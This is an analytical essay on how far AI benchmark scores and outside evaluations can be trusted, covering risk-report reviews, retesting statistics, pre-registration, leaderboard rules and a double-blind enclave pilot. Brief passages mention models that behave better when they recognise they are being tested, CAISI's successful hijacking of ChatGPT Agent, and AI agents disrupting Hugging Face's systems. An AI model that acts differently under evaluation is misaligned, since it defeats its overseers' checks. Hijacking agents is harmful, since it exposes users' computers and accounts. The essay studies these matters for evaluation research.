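METR (2026) found an error in another Anthropic document, the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of later evidence from its own tests and elsewhere. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report,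 so it published two reviews, one of the original and one of the planned revision, and recommended that people read the first.

### What government testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 they published joint reports on their early tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For many later models, the public has had to rely on the developers' accounts of the testing. For example, all the government testing times that miclchen found for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came from Anthropic's system cards.

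A developer's own account of outside testing can include bad news. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents. The attack succeeded about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer an agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fairly described the episode as a successful collaboration, but it also chose what to include in the account.

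Some government institutes have tried to set a standard for their own reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, non-binding guidance that Canada's innovation department (ISED) published for an international network of these institutes, advises evaluators to release enough information for people to understand and trust the results and use them responsibly.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The legal site Lawfare noted in October that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so government testers could have about as long as the EU code recommends. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

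The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn which companies the framework covers, which criteria the evaluators use, who the government's "trusted partners" are or how anyone reached a decision. Its objection doesn't depend on its general scepticism of government regulation. If a company announces that its model passed, nobody outside can check what the model passed. Particular tests of cyberattacks or weapons may need to be secret, but it is harder to see why the list of companies or the general criteria would.

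A second American arrangement is also vague about methods. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters, adds that the document gives no clear instructions for carrying them out.

European rules go further. Companies that sign the EU code of practice promise to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't require large developers to use outside evaluators, but it does require them to disclose to what extent outside evaluators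 took part in their risk assessments.

### Does the need for access soften the results?

Since METR takes no money from developers, doubts about its independence are mostly about access. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite METR back, and METR would then lose the early models and internal data that make its reports worth reading. One reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

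METR has acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to contest. This is direct evidence that dependence on companies affects what evaluators publish, even if it had little or no effect on METR's main conclusions.

SecureBio may be under more pressure. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, although nothing suggests that it has done so.

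The best evidence against the worry is that Anthropic kept working with METR after METR criticised its risk report in May 2026. METR's *Updates* lists a test of Opus 5.5 in September and reviews of two more sections of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. Anthropic also gave METR its highest level of access in that period. But METR had agreed with the company's main conclusion in May, and METR is so well known that dropping it would have attracted attention. The experience of a smaller evaluator with a more damaging result would tell us more.

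Like Epoch and Artificial Analysis, METR can test released models without asking anyone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. Three of them, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, had no company involvement. Losing early access would therefore delay a capability score by a few weeks, but an evaluator would have no other way to learn about a company's internal incidents or the models it never releases.

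Defenders of the current agreements reply that evaluators get deeper access only by agreeing to secrecy, because no developer will show an outsider its unreleased models and internal incidents if a rival can read about them the next week. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for such material. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators also have secrets, such as held-out test questions, so good technical protection would help both sides.

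Evaluators also increasingly need deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave better than usual, so evaluators have to look inside the model as well as at its answers. A rule that evaluators must be free to publish everything could leave them with only the access that any customer has. METR's November report on Anthropic shows what the public can gain when evaluators accept limits on publication in return for deeper access. The acceleration became visible when METR included models that Anthropic had not released, and it was much less clear from released models alone.

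This defence is strongest when evaluators can refuse a bad arrangement, as Apollo did, or tell readers about its terms, as METR usually does. But refusing leaves the public without a result, and evaluators can disclose redactions only if their agreement allows it, which the one METR and Redwood accepted with OpenAI did not.

There is no documented case in which a developer blocked an evaluator's conclusion about a model or cut off access because of criticism. The nearest example is a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers involved said the main conclusions stayed the same. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since asked, in an open letter, for independent evaluations and for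 protection of evaluators against retaliation. They consider retaliation a real danger, but their letter isn't evidence that a company has retaliated.

The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Other evaluators probably take similar precautions. If a developer stopped a report before publication, outsiders would see no sign that the evaluation had taken place.

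## What testing after release can and cannot correct

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account and enough money can test it and publish the result without the developer's approval. Whether this corrects the launch score depends on which of the developer's choices distorted it.

### Choices that a retest can check

A retest works best when the launch score came from a version that customers can't get. Testers can then run the public version instead, as Arena did with Llama 4 Maverick. The check is most reliable when the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can download the same file and repeat the test years later. With a closed model, testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers and trust that the same model answers each time. Testers sometimes plan the second test in advance. ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that one entry's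 cost is provisional and that ARC Prize will retest the model after its release.

Repeated runs correct a lucky *run*. Epoch AI notes that testers usually run GPQA between 8 and 32 times and average the results. The benefit has a limit, because repetition doesn't change the questions. If a test has n questions and the tester runs it R times, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/R) / n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W is the average variance of a single answer to a given question. Suppose a model always solves 140 of 200 questions, never solves 20, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 80%, V is 0.11 and W is 0.05. On these 200 questions, a single run has a standard error of 1.6 points, and an average of 16 runs has one of 0.4. But as an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of this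 kind, the standard error falls only from 2.8 points to 2.4. A tester who wants a better estimate than that needs more questions.

Artificial Analysis roughly follows this logic. It runs the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, once per model, but runs a set of 100 tasks about long documents five times. It also reports when a lead is too small to mean much. In its test of office work, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,824, and Artificial Analysis noted that their confidence intervals overlapped.

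An outside tester can correct for unequal *harnesses* by running every model in the same one. Testing rival models also supplies the scores missing from a launch table. But the same setup can still suit one model better than another, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders can also run the benchmarks that a developer left out. The Artificial Analysis index uses the same nine tests for every model, whatever the developer chose to publish. Outsiders can't run tests that a developer wrote and keeps private, such as Google's Natural2Code.

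### What stays hidden

Retesting a released model cannot recover the scores of the variants its developer discarded. In the example above, the best of ten runs would average about 2.4 points too high. A tester who repeats the test will find the true average of 80% and can correct for the excess. But a single run comes out that high by chance about 6% of the time, so the tester can't tell from one launch whether the developer picked the best of ten runs or ran the test once and got lucky.

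Retests across many launches would reveal more than a retest of one. If developers publish their scores without selecting among them, those scores should be lower than the retest scores about as often as they are higher. Six of seven developers reported higher GPQA scores than Epoch AI measured, but this is only weak evidence of selection, because seven coin flips give six or more heads about 6% of the time.

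Outsiders can't test a model that its developer never releases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from the public in June 2026, so independent testers could not evaluate it, although Claude Fable 5 was the same model with added safeguards. For readers who want to know how far a company's technology has advanced, the lack of independent testing may matter more than any error in a released model's score.

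A later score also can't undo the attention that the first one received. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* says that the scores Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish after a release aren't the ones people cite most often. It gives no count, but this fits what happened with Astra's 99.9%. Readers can also miss corrections to outside scores. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a news brief based on Artificial Analysis' launch-week results, describes Astra as performing about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. That was no longer true after Artificial Analysis revised its index.

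### New questions and hidden questions

A rerun of the same questions can't reveal contamination. To detect it, testers can write similar questions after the model's release.

The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the tester should also give both sets to other models. Suppose the suspect model scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. If three comparison models also lose about ten points, the new questions are probably just harder. If they lose only one or two, the suspect model's score on the old set was probably inflated. The best comparison models are ones that finished training before the original benchmark came out, because they can't have learned its questions.

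Good new questions are expensive to write. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a set of office tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, cost at least $566,000 to produce. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, or about 12,000 hours of skilled work. The paper reports only low-to-medium confidence in this figure. The researchers had a language model generate questions for 43 occupations for less than $1,000, but they were promoting this method, and GDPval's tasks may well be better.

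Testers also have to pay this cost more than once. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats benchmarks like machinery that wears out, because models improve past them and questions leak into training data. It argues that replacements get more expensive as models improve, because only a small and slow-growing group of experts can write hard enough questions. The paper argues this from theory and doesn't measure it, but the cost of GDPval makes it plausible.

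A hidden test set lasts longer than a public one, but only if developers don't store the questions that testers send them. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's terms of service required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to expose its private tasks on those terms and did not run its verified tests. The public therefore had no ARC Prize score at launch, even though Anthropic had not forbidden anyone to test the model.

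### Scales that merge many benchmarks

Combining many results also helps counter selective reporting, because no single flattering score counts for much. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this with the method of Ho and colleagues. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if results from other models link their tests. The method adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, so a developer gains nothing by reporting only easy ones. If a model has scores on ten similar tests and one score is ten points too high, the error raises the overall estimate only about as much as one extra point on every test.

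The index can still be misleading if a developer publishes only results from tests that suit its model unusually well. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results, but four well-chosen results could still make a model look too strong. Their data also mixed Epoch's own runs, which used consistent setups, with results from elsewhere, which generally didn't. Epoch AI relies on benchmark creators to verify results from official leaderboards. And because models specialise, a buyer who needs a model for programming should look at the coding tests.

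A merged score depends heavily on which tests go into it. Artificial Analysis has published nine versions of its Intelligence Index since January 2026. The table gives two models' scores at maximum effort on three of those versions. The figures come from OpenAI's launch table and three Artificial Analysis sources: *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

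| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use when each model came out, early September | 66 | 61 | −5 |
| Revised, September 9 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Version 5, from October | 49 | 57 | +8 |

Astra went from five points behind to eight points ahead as Artificial Analysis removed several older tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and added harder programming and science tasks. None of the three rankings is wrong, but the difference between a launch-day score and one from October reflects changes to the index more than the abilities of either model.

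### What a full run costs

In 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. In June 2026, a full run of its index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Humanity's Last Exam alone cost about $2,200 with Fable 5, the most Artificial Analysis (2026) had spent on that test for any model.

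Newer tests cost even more, because models now work on each task for much longer. At the second-highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $2.72 per index task in early September and $10.85 per task on version 5 of the index. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

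*AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models write advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, reports that running nine models on 341 tasks cost $125,606. Failed attempts accounted for 62% of that, and the 125 tasks that at most one model solved accounted for more than half. Dropping the hardest tasks would save money, but those are the ones most likely to separate the next generation of models.

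| Test in 2026 | What the testers ran | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GardenBench | About 105 short tasks on up to 16 models | About $50 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks on Claude Fable 5 | About $2,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | About $2,200 |
| Artificial Analysis index, June version | Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 |
| AutoformBench | 341 tasks on each of nine models | $125,606 |
| ARC-AGI-3, private games | GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses | About $358,500 |

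The last figure is the sum of the 12 costs that ARC Prize published for Astra. Few university groups could afford that for one model on one benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen dramatically, while the overall cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen. It describes independent academic testing as prohibitively expensive and attributes the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis to this expense. So the public increasingly depends on testers that can pay, some of which have AI companies as clients or donors.

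### How long outside scores take

The delay before outside results appear depends mostly on access. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before their releases and published its results on launch day. ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days. Testers without early access can begin only when customers can. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but the US government forced the company to withdraw it on June 12. The model returned on July 1, as Lawfare reported, so outsiders could not check the launch scores for almost three weeks.

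Setting up a test properly usually takes longer than running it, especially for open models. Astra takes 19.2 minutes for an average task in the Artificial Analysis index, and a tester can run many tasks at once. But Epoch AI explains that testers of open models have to try different hosts and settings until they can reproduce a known score, and it names this work as one of the main reasons these evaluations take so long.

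That method also makes the outside score less independent. If the known score comes from the developer, a tester who adjusts the setup until the scores match will tend to confirm the developer's number even if it is wrong. It is safer to calibrate the setup on an older model whose score several organisations have measured, then use it unchanged on the new one.

### Changes behind the same name

A developer can change a closed model without renaming it, so a retest in October may not measure the model that came out in July. The clearest example Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite is an older study in which GPT-4 correctly identified prime numbers 84% of the time in March 2023 and 51% in June.

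GardenBench asks models the same questions day after day to detect changes to them. In late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly from one day to the next, and two days later OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. In August, Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places several times. GardenBench's developers suggest that changes to the models might also explain these fluctuations.

Chance is a simpler explanation for most of them. GardenBench gives each model one attempt at each question. If a model has an even chance of answering correctly on a fifth of the 105 or so questions, its scores on two days will typically differ by about three points even if the model hasn't changed. Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72% over the period, so they should swap places often. The July drop coincides with a real change, but the drop was too small to show on its own that the model had got worse. Several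 runs a day would make such a monitor much more sensitive, but also more expensive.

Anthropic also screens requests to Fable 5 with separate safety programs called classifiers. It can adjust them at any time, and doing so would change the test results even if the model stayed the same.

### When the outside score is too low

Outside testers can make mistakes, and most technical mistakes lower a score, since a failure such as a dropped connection cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. People still tend to trust the outside score when it conflicts with the developer's, because outside testers have less reason to exaggerate.

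Besides the rejected requests and empty answers that Epoch AI found at some hosts, several hosts cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. OpenAI's largest open gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA questions, and some hosts didn't allow that many. A model cut off in the middle of its reasoning gets no credit for the question, and a tester who looks only at the final score won't know that the cutoff lowered it.

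Grading can also be wrong. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs in its SciCode test 60 seconds to run, and so failed code that was correct but slow. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models. It now retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews any question that still fails, and withholds results if persistent failures have affected them.

Refusals can have a far larger effect. Vals AI, a testing company, calculated two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, the score was 93.2%, the second highest on Vals AI's list. When Vals AI counted blocked questions as failures, the score was 55.6%, in 94th place. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points. Neither GPQA score measures how well Fable 5 itself can answer science questions,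 because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts as failures some questions that Fable 5 might have answered correctly without its safeguards. A chemist deciding whether to subscribe would want to see both.

Leaving out the blocked questions doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining questions form a different test that may be easier or harder. The tester would have to score the rival models on the same reduced set to compare them fairly.

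### A developer's 80 and an outsider's 70

Suppose a developer reports 80% on a test with 200 questions, and an outside tester measures 70% after the release. The developer's model got 160 answers right and the outsider's run got 140. Before calling the gap inflation, a reader or tester should check the following, roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Did both use the same version of the test and the same scoring rule? If the benchmark's owners corrected its questions between the two runs, or one side allowed several attempts per question, the scores aren't comparable.
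2. Did both run the same model? The exact version, the reasoning effort and any fallback to another model all matter.
3. Could chance explain the gap? If both used the same 200 questions, and 40 of them are toss-ups for the model, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Ten points is far too much for luck. With two different sets of 200 questions, the standard error is about 4.3 points, and the case is weaker.
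4. How many answers are missing? Suppose the outsider's records show eight requests that failed at the host. The tester repeats them and gets seven right answers, which raises the score to 147 out of 200, or 73.5%.
5. Did the limits or the grader reject good work? Suppose ten answers stopped at the length limit, and six of them are right once the tester raises it. Three more were correct but in an unexpected format. The score is now 156 out of 200, or 78%.
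6. Does the gap close in the developer's harness? If the developer has published its prompts and tools, the tester can run the model with them and report that score separately.
7. Do other developers' models also score lower with this tester? If they all lose about ten points, the tester's setup is the likely cause.

In this example, the fifth check leaves a gap of two points, which could be due to chance. The developer's 80% was probably a fair measurement, and the outsider's 70% mostly reflected technical faults. But the tester has to look just as hard for errors that raised the score. Epoch AI warns, for instance, that a model with web access can sometimes find the test's original questions and answers online. A tester who looks only for errors that lowered the score, and stops when the two scores agree, has not really tested the developer's claim.

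Suppose the gap remains after these checks, and other developers' models score as expected. Choosing the best of ten runs would explain only about 2.4 of the ten points. Leaked questions would not explain the gap either, because the released model would have benefited from them in both tests. Most likely, the developer tested a better variant that customers can't get or used a setup it hasn't disclosed. It would then be reasonable to call the 80% inflated as a description of the product, and to ask the developer for its records.

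Testing after release sometimes can't explain why a result differs from the published score. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of three points. With that many runs, Epoch's lower score is very unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because organisations that run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature.

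## Rules that bind a developer before the score is known

Retesting a model can't show how many scores its developer saw before publishing one. Asking for the records doesn't help either, because a developer that ran a test ten times can delete nine results and hand over a single file, just as if it had run the test once.

A duty to disclose everything afterwards has the same weakness, because by then the developer knows which disclosures would hurt it, and outsiders can't prove that a deleted run existed. Before the first run, the developer doesn't know what the score will be. If it commits itself then and leaves a record with someone else, any later change of mind will be visible.

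### Registering a test

A developer or tester registers a test by filing its plan with a third party before the run. The plan would name the exact model variant, benchmark version, harness, reasoning effort, number of runs and scoring rule. If OpenAI had registered GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 test at maximum effort, its launch table would have had to show 98.6% instead of 99.9%. That correction is small, but the plan would also have named the harness, which mattered far more.

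A public register would also make omissions visible. In Dye's model, developers can hide low scores because readers don't know which developers ran the test. If readers could look that up, they would suspect a low score whenever a registered test had no published result, and most developers would do better to publish.

A company that doesn't want to give away a coming launch could publish only a hash of its plan, a short string that a program computes from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash. PeerBench, a system of supervised AI exams proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would have question writers publish hashes of their questions and answers in advance and later reveal a random sample, so that they couldn't swap questions after seeing how a model did. A developer, however, could submit ten hashed plans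 and reveal only the one that turned out well, so the register would have to show how many plans each company had submitted and require it to reveal all of them eventually.

Registration can also prevent testers from correcting mistakes. In Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, three government institutes compared their results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Singapore first measured 89.9%. After debugging, it got 96.2%, in line with the 94.8% measured by the British institute and the 96.4% measured by the American one. A sensible rule would allow that correction if the tester published both scores and the reason for the change. Without such a condition, teams will tend to look for bugs only when a score disappoints them. The exercise led the institutes to discuss registering experiments and agreeing in advance how to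 report negative results.

The bigger problem is that a developer that has the questions can run the test privately many times, then register a plan it already knows will score well. Registration therefore works best when someone else holds the questions.

### The antidepressant trials

Drug trials provide a precedent. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that companies must register a trial in advance if they intend to use it to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA therefore knows about failed trials even if no journal publishes them. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that the FDA's review leaves companies less room to manipulate the analysis.

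In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the published journal articles. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 remained unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the published trials.

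Two kinds of selection contributed about equally to that gap. If the journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA saw them, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. Leaving trials out raised the share of positive results from 51% to 73%, and flattering descriptions of failed trials raised it from 73% to 94%. Some of these descriptions, according to *The cumulative effect*, left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. An AI developer could do much the same by changing the scoring rule or the harness after a poor result. A register that recorded only the name of the benchmark would not reveal such a change.

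Registration with the FDA let Turner's team measure the selective publication years after some of the drugs had gone on sale, but it did not prevent it. Reporting may have improved since. *The cumulative effect* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74. Subtracting the original trials from its totals suggests that companies published 11 of 16 failed trials of the newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for the older ones. The numbers are small, and the subtraction assumes that both studies classified the older trials alike.

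The comparison with AI fails in several places. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but no regulator has to accept a launch table before a company can sell a model. A drug trial is also hard to hide because it takes months or years and involves hospitals and patients, while a benchmark run may take an afternoon on the company's own computers. Developers also test checkpoints constantly while building a model. Registering every run would make the useful entries hard to find, but registering only the runs meant for publication would bring back the rehearsal problem.

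AI benchmarks are much easier to repeat than drug trials, and outsiders can often do so within days of a model's release. So the gap between 51% and 94% isn't an estimate for AI launch tables, though it does show how far selective reporting can go in a field full of careful people.

### Publishing every score and limiting the variants

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations to Arena, three of them about models already on the leaderboard. Under those three, Arena would retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, choose match-ups according to how uncertain the ratings are, and list every model it removes. By their count, Arena had silently dropped 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of removed models named 47.

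The other two recommendations deal with selection. Arena would permanently publish every submitted score, including those of private variants, and would set a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time per developer.

The ban on withdrawal stops developers from choosing which score to show. It applies from submission, so a developer couldn't avoid it by cancelling the launch, as it could under ARC Prize's 30-day rule. Arena objects to publishing scores for models that nobody can use, and its current policy still lets a developer withdraw an unreleased model. If Arena held back the losing scores until launch day to protect commercial secrets, it would also need a separate deadline for models that never launch.

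A more serious objection is that some developers would probably stop submitting candidates and test them in-house instead. But choosing a model in-house would distort its published score less than choosing it on Arena. If Meta had chosen among 27 variants with its own paid raters and sent only the winner to Arena, the luck in the raters' votes would not have carried over to Arena's votes. The winner might still have deserved a high rating, but its initial rating would not have included the error of up to 12 points that comes from using the same votes to pick the best of 27 and to rate it.

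The public would also lose the chance to try the candidates on Arena, and nobody outside the company would know how many there had been. Small developers would suffer more than large ones such as OpenAI and Google, which can compare variants on their own users. Cohere's internal tests, for example, did not distinguish two versions that Arena's voters rated 38 points apart.

A ban on withdrawal barely constrains a developer on a public benchmark such as GPQA, because the developer already has the questions and never has to submit anything.

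A limit on variants reduces luck, but it also gives up real improvement. The table uses the same formulas as before, with 3,000 votes per variant:

| Variants tested | Error if all are equally good | Error if true ratings have a spread of 15 | Real gain if true ratings have a spread of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| 27 | 12 | 4 to 5 | 28 |

With a limit of three variants, the worst error falls from 12 points to five. If the variants really differ, however, the limit removes only two or three points of luck, and the developer also loses 16 points of real improvement, at least in the judgment of Arena's voters. The better argument for a limit is therefore fairness to developers who can't test 27 variants. The limit would have to apply to each released model, because a limit on simultaneous tests would still let a developer test three variants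 a week for nine weeks.

### Confirming which model was tested

The easiest of these rules to adopt requires a developer to promise in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It targets the kind of substitution that embarrassed Meta, and Arena already requires such a promise for models it lists shortly before their release. The rule can't prevent best-of-N selection, in which a developer tests several versions and releases the one that scores highest, because the developer can truthfully confirm that the released model is the one that earned the score.

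Bucknall and colleagues argue that a promise may not be enough, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. This gives a developer an incentive to have one version audited and sell another. It may also want to keep version details secret because they could reveal how it built the model. The researchers suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that shows only whether two versions are the same. An evaluator could then cite the identifier in its report, and customers could look for it in the product.

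Someone still has to check that the identifier is accurate, which is hard with a closed model. The rule also has to specify whether models with the same weights but a different system prompt or reasoning setting count as identical.

### The Ladder

A different method limits what developers can learn from repeated tests. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed it in *The Ladder* (2015) for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and a leaderboard scores them against hidden answers. Under their method, the leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score.

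This protects against a simple attack. A team can submit many sets of random answers to a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Some sets will score slightly above 50% by luck. The team keeps those, reverses the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each set in the vote matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, so the majority vote matches them much more often. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports that this attack raised a score on 1,000 questions from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The team would still get about half of any new questions right.

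Under the Ladder, most of those random guesses return the old score, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. With k submissions and n hidden answers, an ordinary leaderboard's error under this attack grows roughly as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst error grows only as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely changes as submissions increase. They also applied a version of it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The top ten hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the protection would have harmed honest teams very little in that contest.

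The Ladder also reduces the advantage a developer can gain by chance from submitting many variants and keeping the best score. For example, a developer might submit ten equally good variants with independent errors to a 1,000-question test, with each answering about 70% correctly. If a new score had to beat the posted one by five points to replace it, the first variant's score would stand about 95% of the time. But the leaderboard would also not show a real improvement of four points, and leading models often differ by less than that.

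Zheng found two further limits. The protection weakens if a team has several accounts, and disappears if it uses a new one for every submission. A leaderboard that treats each codenamed variant as a separate entrant has the same problem. The second limit is test size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng's guarantee requires about 1,000 questions for a precision of ten points and a million for one point, while FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 41 private problems. This is a worst-case guarantee, and few developers are trying to decode the answers, but it provides little assurance for small, expensive benchmarks. The Ladder also can't help when a developer runs the test itself and sees every score.

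Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine in October 2026, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Several of these rules work only if the developer never sees the questions. With a closed model, that would normally require the developer to hand over the weights, which few companies would consider. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other has good reason to keep secret. They argued in 2025 that existing methods neglected the evaluator's side. Evaluators need to keep questions out of training data, and they may need to protect some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, because the questions themselves could be dangerous. They may also want to hide their scoring methods so that developers can't tailor a model to those methods.

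On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side saw the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it as the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

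1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software that is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the software is what they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and any code for the evaluation. Both use encrypted connections.
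4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whomever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. AVERI, an institute for verifying and evaluating AI, tested the model with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test,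 using its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

This went well beyond the previous trial in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK institute tried the software with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that neither side had anything secret to protect. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

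The guarantee was weaker than the announcement suggests. Google would have needed a major engineering effort to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, which it knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published hash, and Google's own services signed and checked the report on what software was running. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from the company that runs the cloud, but here that company's own model was being tested. AVERI had much better protection than a promise not to store its questions, but it still had to trust Google in several places.

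Enclave software can also have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits reported 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a different enclave system, WhatsApp's, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). That system loaded some settings after hashing its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added code that the hash didn't cover. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for a similar system, describes the hardware as ready for use but says that developers still have to build and test the evaluation software. The largest models would also need many chips working together, which the pilot didn't test.

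### Can a developer still withhold a bad result?

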